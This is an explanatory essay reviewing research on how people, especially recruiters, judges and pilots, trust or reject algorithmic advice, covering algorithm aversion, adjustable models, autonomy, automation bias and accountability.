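The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment gave too little weight to an AI that was more accurate than most of them. Dell'Acqua's recruiters contradicted a near-perfect AI about 15 percent of the time. A well-known explanation is that people stop trusting an algorithm once they have seen it make a mistake. Good experiments support this, but they test a fairly narrow situation. In other experiments, people preferred an algorithm's advice to a person's.

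### Watching an algorithm make mistakes

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments with almost 2,400 participants. In the first, 361 people played business school admissions officers. They read facts about real past applicants, such as test scores, work experience and interview quality, and predicted each applicant's later rank among classmates on a scale from 0 to 100. The ranking combined grades, the respect of fellow students, the prestige of the first employer and career progress after two years. A statistical model also predicted the rankings from the same facts.

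Before the paid part, participants were randomly assigned to four groups. One group predicted the results of 15 applicants and learned the true result after each prediction. Another saw the model's predictions for 15 applicants, along with the true results. A third did both, and the fourth did neither. Everyone then faced ten new applicants, with a $1 bonus for each prediction within 5 points of the true result. They had to choose in advance whether their own predictions or the model's would determine the bonus for all ten.

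Using the model's predictions would have earned participants $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for using their own. In two other experiments, people ranked American states by their number of departing airline passengers, and the model's average error was about half theirs. Another experiment repeated the admissions task, but participants chose between the model and another person.

In all four experiments that varied what people saw beforehand, those who had seen the model's predictions were less likely to choose it. Seeing their own mistakes did not make them less likely to choose their own predictions in the same way. In *Algorithm Aversion*, a short review of the paper, Kluver puts the share who chose the model at about 60 to 70 percent among people who had not seen it perform and about 20 to 40 percent among those who had. The second range seems too low for the airline task. The paper's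 significance tests imply that seeing both forecasters lowered the share choosing the model by about 40 percentage points in the first experiment, but only about 15 points in the airline experiments.

Of the participants who saw both the model and a human make forecasts, 83 percent saw the model make smaller errors on average. Even these people chose the model less often than people who had not seen its forecasts, and the difference was clear in three of the four experiments. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people abandon an algorithm more quickly than they abandon a person who makes the same mistake.

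However, the model's advantage may have been hard to notice in the admissions task. A bonus of $1.78 means its predictions were close enough less than 18 percent of the time, compared with about 14 percent for the participants. At those rates, the model would get between two and three of the 15 practice applicants right, and a participant about two. The researchers calculated average errors, but participants had to judge them from memory. The effect may have been smaller in the airline task because the model's much larger advantage was easier to notice, although the two tasks also differed in other ways.

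Participants also began with unrealistic expectations. In the larger airline experiment, people who had seen no predictions expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right and themselves to rank 17. In fact, the model ranked 6 correctly and people ranked 2. It was therefore reasonable to lose some confidence in the model, but a mistake to switch to an even worse forecaster.

### People who preferred the algorithm

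Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked people to make an estimate, showed them some advice and let them revise their answer. Half the participants read that the advice came from other people, and half that it came from an algorithm. Both groups saw the same number, which was the average of earlier participants' answers, so both descriptions were true.

The table shows the average weight of advice, from 0 (ignored) to 1 (adopted).

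| Task | Advice "from people" | Advice "from an algorithm" |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing a man's weight from a photograph | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Predicting a song's place in the charts | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Predicting how much someone would like a possible date | 0.26 | 0.38 |

Logg and colleagues showed the dating experiment to 119 academic researchers and offered a prize for accurate predictions, but on average the researchers wrongly expected people to give the algorithm less weight.

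Another experiment used the airline task from *Algorithm Aversion*, but participants saw no past predictions. In one group, 88 percent chose the model over another participant, while in the other, 66 percent chose it over themselves. Both groups had about the same confidence in the model, but people trusted their own judgement more than a stranger's.

The preference for algorithms disappeared among experts. Logg and colleagues compared 301 members of the public with 70 national security professionals, most of whom worked for the US government, on one weight estimate and three forecasts about business and world events. The public gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from people, while the professionals gave little weight to either. When the advice came from an algorithm, the professionals' forecasts were less accurate than the public's. This accuracy result comes from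 only three events, and the advice was badly wrong for one of them, so it is weak evidence about how much accuracy experts lose by ignoring algorithms. The little weight the professionals gave to either source suggests that experts who reject an algorithm may simply take little advice from anyone, rather than dislike machines in particular.

### How the two findings fit together

Logg and colleagues point out that their participants had never seen the algorithm make a mistake. In the earlier experiments, people who hadn't seen the model make mistakes had also preferred it or been roughly indifferent. On this account, people start with a good opinion of algorithms and lose it when they see errors. But Logg and colleagues also cite a study by Dijkstra (1999) in which people continued to prefer a computer's advice after seeing it fail.

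How people respond to an algorithm also depends on what they compare it with. In most of Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, the alternative was the participant's own judgement, which people tend to overrate. Logg and colleagues mostly compared advice from an algorithm with advice from strangers. In studies of advice in general, people move only 30 to 35 percent of the way toward another person's estimate, although moving halfway would usually make them more accurate. Some apparent aversion to algorithms is therefore probably overconfidence in one's own judgement.

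Boston University's *Algorithm Appreciation*, a summary of the research, reports another possible explanation, that people accept algorithms when deciding for others and resist them when deciding for themselves. This does not explain the contrast between these two papers very well, because participants in both made predictions about other people or states and earned any bonus themselves.

The two findings can describe the same person, because researchers judge people's reliance on an algorithm by two standards: how much they rely on a person's advice, and how much they should rely on the algorithm to be as accurate as possible. In a further experiment, Logg and colleagues told participants that their advice came either from one randomly chosen person or from an algorithm based on 314 people's estimates. The weight of advice was 0.24 for the person and 0.34 for the algorithm. Participants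 showed appreciation by the first standard but aversion by the second, because they should have adopted the algorithm's answer almost completely.

A recruiter might similarly welcome a new screening test when she has seen only the supplier's brochure, then lose faith in it after three of the applicants it recommended leave within a month. Her own failed hires are less likely to make her doubt her interviewing. If she has done the job for twenty years, she may never have given the test much weight.

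### What hundreds of experiments show on average

Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, combined 442 results from 163 studies with about 82,000 participants. They argue that people prefer AI to humans only when they think both that the AI is more capable than a human at the task and that the task does not require treating someone as an individual.

Their measure, Cohen's *d*, is the difference between two average answers divided by the standard deviation, which describes how much answers vary from person to person. If people rate their trust in a doctor or an AI from 1 to 7, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points, a *d* of −0.50 means the AI's average rating is 0.7 points lower than the doctor's. If one rating of each were picked at random, the doctor's would be higher about 64 times in 100. With a *d* of −0.21, it would be higher about 56 times in 100, which is close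 to an even split.

Qin and colleagues found an effect in favour of AI (*d* = 0.27) when both conditions held, and against it (*d* = −0.50) otherwise. The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* gives the average for each combination of these conditions. The averages shown here exclude eight extreme results.

| | Individual treatment seems unnecessary | Individual treatment seems necessary |
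|---|---|---|
| AI seems more capable | 0.27 | −0.43 |
| AI does not seem more capable | −0.47 | −0.36 |

When people think an AI is more capable than a human, the need for individual treatment makes a large difference to which they prefer. Otherwise, they prefer a human whether or not individual treatment is needed. So a supplier's promise of more personal service probably won't persuade a recruiter who doubts that its test works.

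Results vary a lot between studies. Even when both conditions hold, the analysis implies that most new studies would find a *d* between −0.14 and 0.67, so some would find a slight preference for humans. "Only" is therefore too strong a word for predicting what will happen in any particular workplace.

Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, analysed 440 results from experiments on how consumers respond to AI. The average *d* was −0.21, and it was close to zero in the most recent years. The aversion was also smaller in more realistic studies, and responses were less negative in business and management than in transport or public safety. Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, similarly found a small and decreasing reluctance to accept AI across 287 results. The three analyses probably include many of the same experiments, so their agreement is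 weaker evidence than it seems. Qin and colleagues, however, found more appreciation for robots than for algorithms without a body, while Zehnle and colleagues found that people responded most negatively to robots.

If Qin and colleagues are right, recruiters will readily use an algorithm to sort 2,000 applications for data entry jobs, where the software seems better at the task and nobody expects individual attention. They will be more reluctant to use one to choose a team leader from three finalists. That seems plausible, but the analyses offer little direct evidence about recruiters. Zehnle and colleagues studied consumers, and several of the hiring studies in Qin and colleagues' analysis are about how applicants feel.

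### Four reasons for aversion

People are less forgiving of a model than of themselves. In the first admissions experiment, participants rated their confidence in the model's predictions and their own from 1 to 5. Confidence in the model averaged 3.04 among people who had seen no predictions and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. Confidence in their own predictions averaged 2.70 in the first group and 2.47 among those who had seen only their own, a difference that could be due to chance.

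The larger airline experiment suggests this explanation is incomplete. After the practice round, participants roughly halved the number of states they expected the model to get exactly right, but they did the same for themselves and still expected the model to get nearly twice as many right. Across the five experiments, most people who were equally confident in both forecasters chose the human, so they seem to have wanted a clear reason to hand over the decision. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) later tested whether people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust it.

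People may reject an algorithm because they believe their case is unique. In an experiment by Promberger and Baron (2006), described by Logg and colleagues, people imagined being patients and followed a recommendation about an operation more often when it came from a doctor than when it came from a computer. *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025), an MIT Sloan article on research by Qin and colleagues, attributes such preferences to patients' feeling that a medical decision requires an understanding of their own circumstances. But people may also prefer a doctor because they reasonably believe that doctors know more.

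The people making predictions have similar beliefs. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants thought people were better than the model at treating each student individually, but they did not think the same about states. They also thought people were better at finding underrated candidates. The model predicted the students' success far better than the participants did, with a correlation of .53 between predicted and actual success, compared with .16 for the participants.

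People may reject an algorithm because they *see the task as subjective*. According to Logg and colleagues, Sinha and Swearingen (2001) found that people relied more on friends than on recommendation software when choosing books and films. But participants in the dating experiment preferred the algorithm, even though attraction is also highly subjective. This may be because they were predicting someone else's reaction, which has a right answer. Hiring also involves predictions with a right answer, such as whether an applicant will stay for a year, although how much a recruiter likes the applicant is a matter of taste.

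Qin and colleagues also had thirteen people rate 93 kinds of decision for how much logical reasoning and how much emotion each involved. Neither rating helped predict when people would prefer AI. This counts against the simple view that people want machines for logical tasks and humans for emotional ones, though a task can be subjective without being emotional.

Some people reject algorithms because they are uneasy about machines making moral choices. Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux (2022), in *Should I Trust the Artificial Intelligence to Recruit?*, cite research by Bigman and Gray (2018) in which people trusted human experts more than algorithms with decisions that require moral judgement. They also describe a hiring study by Langer and colleagues (2021), whose participants considered a human more trustworthy than an automated system. Langer and colleagues explained this by saying that ethical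 questions require human abilities. The participants might also have thought that a human would choose better employees. Evidence that the algorithm is accurate could answer that doubt, but it would not satisfy someone who thinks it wrong for software to decide who gets a job.

### Good reasons for doubt

Dietvorst and colleagues could call their participants' choices mistaken because they had ruled out the usual justifications for rejecting a model. The participants had the same information as the model, learned the true results during practice, and earned money for accurately predicting the same outcomes. Recruiters often have none of these advantages, so some of their distrust may be justified.

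A recruiter may have no reliable evidence that the tool works. She can't tell from a score of 41 out of 100 how often people with that score succeed. She won't learn quickly from experience whether the tool works, even if she records every result. Suppose 80 percent of the people hired on the tool's recommendation do well, compared with 70 percent of those she chooses herself. After 20 hires from each group, there is still about a 30 percent chance that her own hires will have done at least as well as the tool's. She also never sees how the rejected applicants would have performed. In this situation, it is sensible to give an unfamiliar score only moderate weight.

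The tool may also predict the wrong thing, or the recruiter may not know what it predicts. The test that Hoffman and colleagues studied mainly predicted how long workers would stay, and Cowgill's algorithm predicted who would receive an offer. A manager who needs someone to train new staff has a good reason to give either score less weight. She would have the same reason to discount an experienced colleague's prediction of the wrong outcome, so this is not prejudice against machines.

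The remaining good reason to override an algorithm is having relevant information that it lacks, such as the dropped internet connection. A feeling that software cannot understand people is not a good reason, because it would apply equally to every applicant.

An employer can test whether recruiters doubt a score for lack of evidence or out of prejudice against algorithms by showing them how well it has predicted performance in the jobs they fill, alongside the results of their own choices. A recruiter who lacked evidence should then rely on the score more. If she still gives it less weight than she would give a colleague with the same record, and can't name a relevant fact that it leaves out, prejudice becomes the more likely explanation.

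### What recruiters say and what they do

Even a recruiter who expresses distrust may follow the algorithm. Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux asked 694 French professionals involved in recruitment to compare two fictional candidates for a human resources manager job, one who matched the job description exactly and one who was clearly less suitable. Some participants had no advice. The others saw a recommendation from either the head of a recruitment agency or a fictional AI product. Each source recommended the right candidate to some participants and the wrong one to others. Those who received advice then rated how far they trusted it.

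| Advice | Average trust (1 to 9) | Ranked the weaker candidate first |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 35.8% |
| Wrong advice from the human expert | 6.9 | 40.0% |
| Wrong advice from the algorithm | 6.5 | 55.4% |

Recruiters said they trusted the human expert more, but the algorithm's wrong advice influenced them more. Most do not seem to have noticed that this advice was wrong. They rated it 6.5 on average, well above the middle of the scale, and rated the algorithm's correct advice only slightly higher, at 6.6. Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux describe the recruiters' behaviour as overtrust in advice they considered unreliable, which the ratings don't quite support. Some recruiters may have assumed that the software had found something in the CVs that they had missed, as the researchers also suggest.

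The contrast between what people said and what they did is also less direct than it sounds, because different people rated the human and the algorithm. The advice also took different forms. Recruiters read the expert's opinion as excerpts from a telephone conversation, while the software ranked the candidates by how closely they matched the job. A precise-looking match rate might have influenced recruiters just as much if a person had calculated it.

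More than half of the recruiters who saw the software's wrong advice put the weaker candidate first, and the more experienced recruiters were, if anything, slightly more likely to make this mistake. Yet an employer that relied on a survey of these recruiters would have expected them to resist the software, and might have spent its training budget on persuading them to trust it.

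## How much does the wish to stay in control explain?

A recruiter may believe that a test is accurate and still refuse to let it decide, because she wants the choice to be hers. People usually call this a wish for autonomy, but the word covers three different things:

- *Discretion*: she has the authority to change the result.
- *Felt control*: she has the sense that she made the decision.
- *Independent judgement*: she decides for reasons of her own.

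She can have any of these without the others. If her employer lets her move every test score by up to two points, she can raise the applicant's 41 to 43, which is still below the cut-off of 50. She may feel more involved, but she has no power over his case. If she writes a careful note about his dropped internet connection and the system rejects him anyway, she has used her own judgement without any discretion. If she can hire anyone she likes but reads only a chatbot's summary of each interview, she has full discretion and probably feels in control, although most of her reasons may have come from the chatbot.

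### A little room to adjust

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst and colleagues asked people to predict real high school students' percentile ranks on a maths test from nine facts about each student. A statistical model used the same facts, and participants knew that its forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Before making 20 forecasts, they chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's. Some could only use the model's forecasts unchanged, while others could adjust them within limits.

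| Setting | What participants could change | Chose the model |
|---|---|---|
| University laboratory | Nothing | 32% |
| University laboratory | 10 of the 20 forecasts, by any amount | 73% |
| University laboratory | Every forecast, by up to 10 percentiles | 76% |
| Online | Nothing | 47% |
| Online | Every forecast, by up to 10 percentiles | 71% |
| Online | Every forecast, by up to 5 percentiles | 71% |
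| Online | Every forecast, by up to 2 percentiles | 68% |

In the laboratory, 68 percent of people refused to use a fixed model, but only about 25 percent refused one they could adjust. Online, refusals fell from 53 to 30 percent. A little control therefore prevented between two-fifths and two-thirds of refusals. Participants who could adjust the model also made smaller errors and earned more, because more of them used it.

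Dietvorst and colleagues expected people to accept a flawed model more readily if they could correct its mistakes. But with a limit of two percentiles, people could correct almost nothing. Even perfect corrections would have cut the average error only from 17.5 to 15.5, which would have left the bonus at 20 cents. The researchers conclude that people wanted some control and cared little about how much. The data is consistent with that, but each participant saw only one limit and could not compare two percentiles with ten. Recruiters might well object if their employer cut their limit from ten to two.

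The researchers repeated the main result with a different forecasting task. In a further experiment with about 2,000 people, they offered some participants another person's forecasts instead of a model's. Letting participants adjust the forecasts by up to five percentiles raised the share choosing the model from 46 to 69 percent, and the share choosing the other person from 21 to 41 percent. So people want some control over forecasts whether they come from a model or a person.

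A third experiment, with 818 people online, tested whether participants would keep using the model after seeing it make mistakes. They made ten forecasts with a method the researchers assigned, learned how large their errors had been, and then chose a method for ten more.

| Method chosen for the second round | Average error, in percentiles |
|---|---|
| The model's forecasts, unchanged | 18.2 |
| The model's forecasts, adjusted by up to 10 | 17.9 |
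| The model's forecasts, adjusted freely | 20.3 |
| The participant's own forecasts | 24.5 |

Limited adjustment did not detectably reduce accuracy, while free adjustment reduced it by about two percentiles. People chose their own method here, so the rows may compare different kinds of people. But the researchers randomly assigned people to be offered either limited or free adjustment, and those offered limited adjustment made smaller errors. In the first round, they were also about as satisfied as people offered free adjustment.

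People who had been able to adjust the model in the first round were also more likely to choose to use it unchanged in the second (30 percent, compared with 12 percent of those who had not). Having control may have improved their opinion of the model. They may also have discovered how poor their own adjustments were, since the other group had made no forecasts of their own in the first round.

### Losing the credit

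Hiring managers have more at stake than a 50-cent bonus. *Threat of Technological Unemployment, Use Intentions, and the Promotion of Structured Interviews* (Nolan, Dalal and Carter, 2020) cites Highhouse (2008), who observed that employers still prefer intuition, although research strongly supports standardised methods. One possible reason, which Dietvorst and colleagues take from Einhorn (1986), is that people expect a formula to make mistakes but think a human could get everything right.

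Paul Meehl suggested in 1986 that professionals resist standard procedures because they fear these will make their own judgement look less valuable. He called this the "threat of technological unemployment". Nolan, Carter and Dalal (2016), in *Threat of Technological Unemployment*, found that people do give hiring managers less credit for a decision when the managers used a structured interview and combined the results analytically. Managers expected to lose this credit, which made them more worried about their value to their employer and less willing to use such methods.

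In the 2020 study, 360 American workers with some hiring experience rated two ways of interviewing candidates for an assistant's job, each on a scale from 1 to 5. In the structured interview, every candidate would answer the same questions, a formula would add up their scores, and the top scorer would get the job. In the unstructured one, the interviewer would choose the questions and rely on her own judgement.

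| | Structured | Unstructured |
|---|---|---|
| Others would see the decision as mine | 2.85 | 4.17 |
| Using this method would threaten my professional worth | 2.80 | 2.21 |
| I would use this method | 2.98 | 3.28 |

Participants expected to lose a lot of credit if they used the structured interview, but they were only slightly less willing to use it. Their average rating of the threat was also below the middle of the scale. The fear of losing credit seems real but fairly mild, at least among people imagining a single hire.

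Nolan and colleagues estimate that this fear lowered willingness to use the structured interview by 0.6 points, more than the whole difference in willingness between the two methods. With the fear held constant, participants slightly preferred the structured interview. This estimate depends on ratings that the same people gave at the same time, and someone who dislikes structured interviews for another reason may rate them lower on everything. The measure of credit also combines two beliefs, that others would think the manager caused the outcome and that she could have changed it, so it can't show whether managers want control itself or the recognition that comes with it.

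Some participants also read that structured interviews predict performance far better than unstructured ones. When the message described this as a loss from using unstructured interviews, 60 percent preferred the structured interview, compared with 36 percent of those who read no such message. This was one of 21 exploratory comparisons, so the result needs to be replicated. Information about accuracy made the unstructured interview seem more threatening, but did not make the structured one seem less threatening. Perhaps managers have less credit to lose by giving up their intuition once they know how poorly it predicts performance.

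### What each concession costs

An employer could let recruiters adjust a formula's predictions or decide how much weight each piece of information gets. Neumann, Niessen and colleagues (2022) tested both in *The effects of autonomy in mechanical prediction on perceived stakeholder perceptions*. They asked 269 people with hiring experience to make 40 predictions of job performance from mental ability scores, conscientiousness scores and unstructured interview ratings. The table shows how well the predictions correlated with performance. The last column compares each method with the algorithm, assuming that the average benefit of choosing applicants by prediction instead of at random is proportional to this correlation.

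| Method | Correlation | Share of the algorithm's benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgement | .16 | 44% |
| Adjusting the algorithm's prediction | .28 | 78% |
| Choosing the weights | .31 | 86% |
| Following the algorithm strictly | .36 | 100% |

Letting people adjust the output therefore led to a loss of .08, and letting them choose the weights led to a loss of .05. Leaving everything to their judgement led to a much larger loss of .20.

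Self-chosen weights probably do well because they prevent the inconsistency that Kuncel and colleagues blamed for the poor record of expert judgement. A recruiter who gives the interview 50 percent, mental ability 30 percent and conscientiousness 20 percent may be giving the interview too much weight, but she has to use the same weights for every applicant.

The two concessions also give her different kinds of autonomy. Choosing the weights lets her put her own reasons into the rule, but gives her no discretion over any single applicant. Adjusting predictions lets her respond to something like the dropped connection. Participants in this experiment had no such information, because they saw only the three numbers the algorithm used. Where recruiters have good private information, adjustment would probably reduce accuracy less than it did here, and might even improve it.

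Compared with people who had to follow the algorithm, people with either form of autonomy expected others to see them as much more in control (a difference of 0.96 standard deviations) and more competent (0.77). But they were only slightly more willing to use the method (0.28, with a plausible range from zero to 0.56). Any reduction in their fear for their professional worth was too small to distinguish from zero.

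*The Autonomy-Validity Dilemma in Mechanical Judgment Procedures* (Neumann, Niessen and colleagues, 2020) reported a larger gain among students. In two studies, with 150 and 192 participants, students predicted applicants' first-year university grades by several methods. They were more willing to use a rule whose weights they had chosen than a model they couldn't change, by 0.54 standard deviations in one study and 0.81 in the other. In the second study, when they could adjust the model's predictions only within limits, they felt about as autonomous as when they relied entirely on their own judgement. These students had tried both methods, so the result partly answers the objection that nobody in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiment could compare one limit with another.

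The model's own predictions were more accurate than the students' under every method. But each student judged only five applicants and only imagined the model deciding alone. The researchers say the results don't establish which compromise is best.

### Recruiters who say they are in charge

All these experiments start with a prediction that somebody can see and change, but generative AI can influence a hiring decision long before that point. For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 recruiting professionals in the United States between September and December 2025, who had all used tools such as ChatGPT or Gemini in hiring. Most said they made the decisions and AI only helped with low-level tasks.

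Their descriptions of their work often suggested otherwise. One director of recruitment said that his organisation used no AI for real decisions. Yet his team used Gemini to transcribe conversations with hiring managers and pick out the themes, and used AI to produce interview questions and the rubric for scoring candidates. His staff once used a rubric without noticing that its seventh item did not belong, and that item distorted their ranking of candidates.

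Another recruiter "almost blindly" moved candidates to the interview stage if an AI agent had approved them. She still felt in control because she was responsible for the result and the bot did only what she told it to. A third gave hiring managers AI summaries of his interviews and said people very rarely went back to the transcripts.

Surati and colleagues call generative AI an "invisible architect" because it shapes the criteria and information used in a decision without seeming to decide anything. If a summary leaves out the dropped connection, the recruiter may reject the applicant for what seem to be her own reasons. Her employer could not detect the summary's influence by counting how often she overrides recommendations, because the summary did not contain one.

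The phrase fits some of these recruiters better than others. The one who relied on the bot knew that it was screening people, and if she had thought about the criteria she gave it, her reasons still shaped the result. She delegated the work and didn't check it, as managers sometimes do with human assistants. The team with the faulty rubric lost more control, because the AI supplied a criterion that nobody had considered.

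Many of the recruiters had not freely chosen to use AI either. Some employers had told them to use it or set annual targets, while other recruiters feared falling behind competitors or needed help with the large number of applications that candidates had written with AI. Several responded by emphasising what they thought AI could not do, such as judging by instinct whether someone would suit the company's culture. This may protect their sense of having a role, but it leads them towards the kind of judgement that has done worst in comparisons with formulas.

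The interviews show how recruiters can feel in control while checking very little. Surati and colleagues did not compare hiring decisions made with and without AI, so we can't tell from the interviews how often it changed who got a job. The sample is also small and selective. The researchers contacted 560 people on LinkedIn, and 19 took part.

### Does biased advice take away autonomy?

Wilson and Caliskan (2025), in *AI’s threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, argue that discrimination and the loss of autonomy can reinforce each other, and that regulation has mostly neglected autonomy. They draw on the résumé-screening experiment by Wilson and colleagues, in which people were free to ignore biased recommendations but mostly followed them. On this view, freedom to override a tool is not enough for autonomy, because a recruiter who wants to treat everyone equally may still end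 up favouring White applicants when a tool’s recommendations favour them. Her decisions then no longer express her values, even though she had discretion.

An obvious reply is that people often take advice from colleagues without losing their autonomy. A recruiter who asks an experienced colleague about an unfamiliar qualification and accepts his answer has made a sensible decision of her own. Following an accurate algorithm could be just as sensible.

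The reply refutes the general claim that influence reduces autonomy, but advice with a hidden bias can still reduce it. A useful test is whether the recruiter would still accept the advice if she knew how the adviser had arrived at it. She would still accept the colleague's answer about the qualification. She would presumably reject a recommendation that depended on an applicant's race, whether it came from software or a colleague. The hidden reason undermines her independent judgement in both cases, though a colleague may be easier to question and she may already know his prejudices.

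The experiment is weak evidence that biased advice overcomes people's own judgement, because the candidates were so closely matched that participants had few reasons of their own to prefer one. To show this effect, researchers would need to record which candidate each participant preferred, and why, before showing the recommendation.

### A real say, or the appearance of one

If staff can refuse to use a model, giving them a little control over its forecasts seems worthwhile. In Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, this led many people to use the model instead of their own, much less accurate forecasts. An employer that can require staff to use the model gains no accuracy by giving them control, since people in the experiments who had to use the model unchanged were at least as accurate as everyone else. But they were also less satisfied, so some control may still be worthwhile if unhappy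 recruiters would otherwise work around the tool.

The benefit to the recruiter is more doubtful. With a cut-off of 50 and an allowance of two points, she can change the outcome only for applicants who score from 48 to 51. For these borderline applicants, the score gives little reason to prefer either decision. The allowance gives her only the appearance of control over the applicant with 41, because she cannot pass him even if she can prove that the test measured his internet connection and not his ability.

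Choosing the weights modestly reduces accuracy but gives her more real influence, because her view of what matters then affects every applicant. However, no set of weights can account for a fault that affected one man's test. To act on what she knows about him, she needs the authority to set his score aside.

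## Does being answerable for a decision improve the use of algorithms?

Suppose the recruiter does have the authority to set aside the score of 41. If she hires the applicant and he fails, her manager will ask why she ignored the test, but nobody will question her if she rejects him. Having to answer for a decision may make people check an algorithm's advice more carefully, but it also gives them a reason to choose whatever is easiest to defend.

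### Who gets the blame

The recruiter can follow the aid or override it, and the aid can be right or wrong.

| | The aid was right | The aid was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| She followed it | Nobody complains | Her manager may blame her, but she can point to the aid |
| She overrode it | Her manager blames her, and the advice she ignored is on file | She was right, though people may not notice |

Let *p* be the chance that the aid is wrong in the case before her. If she cares only about avoiding blame, she should override when

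*p* > blame for a failed override / (blame for a failed override + blame for following wrong advice)

If a recruiter's manager blames her equally for wrongly overriding the aid and wrongly following it, she will override it when she is more than 50 percent sure it is wrong. This threshold matches the accuracy rule when both errors do equal harm. If he blames her three times as much for a failed override, the threshold rises to 3/(3 + 1), or 75 percent. A recruiter who is 60 percent sure the aid is wrong will then follow it, although overriding it would be better for her employer.

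The opposite can happen after a scandal over an algorithm, when "the computer recommended it" has become an embarrassing excuse. If following wrong advice brings three times as much blame as overriding correct advice, the threshold falls to a 25 percent chance that the advice is wrong, so she will override advice that has a 70 percent chance of being right.

A moderate fear of overriding may do little harm. In the earlier example of 100 applicants, the recruiter was right in 7 of the 8 disputes (87.5 percent) where she knew a concrete fact. With a threshold of 75 percent, she still makes those eight overrides and gets 84 decisions right. The threshold reaches 90 percent only if her manager blames failed overrides nine times as heavily as mistakes made by following the aid. She then follows the aid in every dispute and gets 78 right. Some extra blame for overriding might even have improved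 hiring by recruiters like those in Hoffman and colleagues' study, who did worst when they made the most exceptions.

Blame also depends on whether anyone sees the mistake. When a recruiter follows a recommendation to reject, her manager never finds out that the applicant would have done well. The blame for following wrong advice is therefore zero and the formula gives a threshold of 100 percent, so a purely self-protective recruiter would never hire the applicant with 41. She would also be willing to reject someone the aid recommends, because nobody would see that mistake either. In practice, the manager's complaints about unfilled jobs limit how many applicants she can reject.

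### When accountability makes people check

People can be surprisingly careless about checking an aid, even if they know that it makes mistakes. Skitka, in *Automation*, a report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students did a simulated flight task that involved watching gauges and a map. Half had an automated monitor that announced events and said what to do. Out of 100 events, it missed six and gave wrong instructions for another six. The students knew that the monitor was fallible and that the gauges and map were always correct. They still followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and almost a quarter of them followed all six. They also overlooked 2.44 of the six events that the monitor missed, compared with 0.18 for students who had no monitor. (The monitor was still worth having, because students with it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events,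 compared with 84 for the others.)

In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick again used a simulated flight task, but made participants answerable for different aspects of their performance. Those answerable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of both kinds, so it matters what people are answerable for. For example, a recruiter whose manager asks only how many files she clears in an hour has no extra reason to open the one that mentions a dropped internet connection.

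Accountability imposed from outside had less effect on professional pilots. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, had airline pilots fly simulated routes on which the automation sometimes failed. Telling pilots that they would be accountable made no significant difference, possibly because professionals already feel as accountable as an experimenter can make them. But pilots who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation were more likely to check it against other instruments, and made fewer errors. The researchers found this only when they looked through the data afterwards, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable in the first place.

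In a smaller experiment, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students used an aid to tell friends from enemies in a simulated battle. The aid was right either 60 or 80 percent of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more mistakes, unless they were accountable for their performance. This would fit with accountability making them check an unreliable aid, but each of the four groups had only about thirteen people.

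### Answering for the process or the result

Most research on accountability does not involve software. In a thesis at Arizona State University, Wilkins cites work by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which accountability reduced some biases and led people to think in more complex ways. Wilkins considers it unclear whether accountability has the same effects when people work with automation.

The best-known review, Lerner and Tetlock's *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), concludes that only some kinds of accountability make people think harder and more self-critically. Accountability works best when people learn, before they form an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. It also helps if the audience cares about accuracy, has a legitimate reason for asking, and is more interested in how people decide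 than in a particular result. People who already know what the audience wants to hear tend to adopt that view, and those who learn of the audience only after deciding tend to defend what they have done.

In hiring, a manager who holds a recruiter accountable only for outcomes will sometimes punish a good decision. If an aid is right 85 percent of the time and the recruiter has no other information, she should follow it, but about 15 of every 100 decisions will still turn out badly. She can't prevent those failures by thinking harder, so the best way to protect herself is to have an excuse ready. Under process accountability, the manager asks whether she opened the candidate's file, what she learned from it, and why that did or didn't outweigh the aid's score. The recruiter can prepare for those questions only by checking the file before she decides.

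None of the experiments described here compares process accountability with outcome accountability for the same algorithmic advice. In *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, León, Chiou and Wilkins studied 40 participants who coordinated with an AI agent. The half who expected to have to justify their strategy shared more resources. But the agent was a partner in managing supplies, not an adviser whose mistakes they had to catch. The case for process accountability in the use of decision aids therefore rests mainly on research about other kinds of judgement.

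There is also reason to expect less from accountability. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla point out in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* that people under greater accountability often work harder and decide better, but can decide worse when they try to anticipate what a third party would prefer. A recruiter who expects her manager to admire numbers may follow an algorithm's score because it will look objective in her report. She can justify rejecting a candidate by saying he scored below the cut-off, without checking the score.

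### A recommendation that makes leniency safer

Kentucky's bail judges offer a test of whether an official recommendation can protect the person who follows it. Until June 2011, a court officer phoned the judge within a day of an arrest to describe the case, and could mention whether a checklist rated the defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again as low, moderate or high. A new law then recommended release without money bail for everyone rated low or moderate risk, but left the checklist unchanged. Judges could still require money bail if they gave the officer a reason, even one as short as "flight risk".

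The recommendation seems to have done more than pass on information, because judges could already hear the risk level and still changed their decisions. Albright analysed about 131,000 cases and found that lenient decisions for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by 50 percent. Part of this rise could have come from the law's requirement that judges consider the risk levels, though Albright estimates that they were already doing so in about 80 percent of cases. After allowing for the other cases, she attributes a 30 to 40 percent rise in lenient decisions in borderline cases to the recommendation itself. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors. These people were obviously low-risk, so judges can hardly have learned anything new from the checklist.

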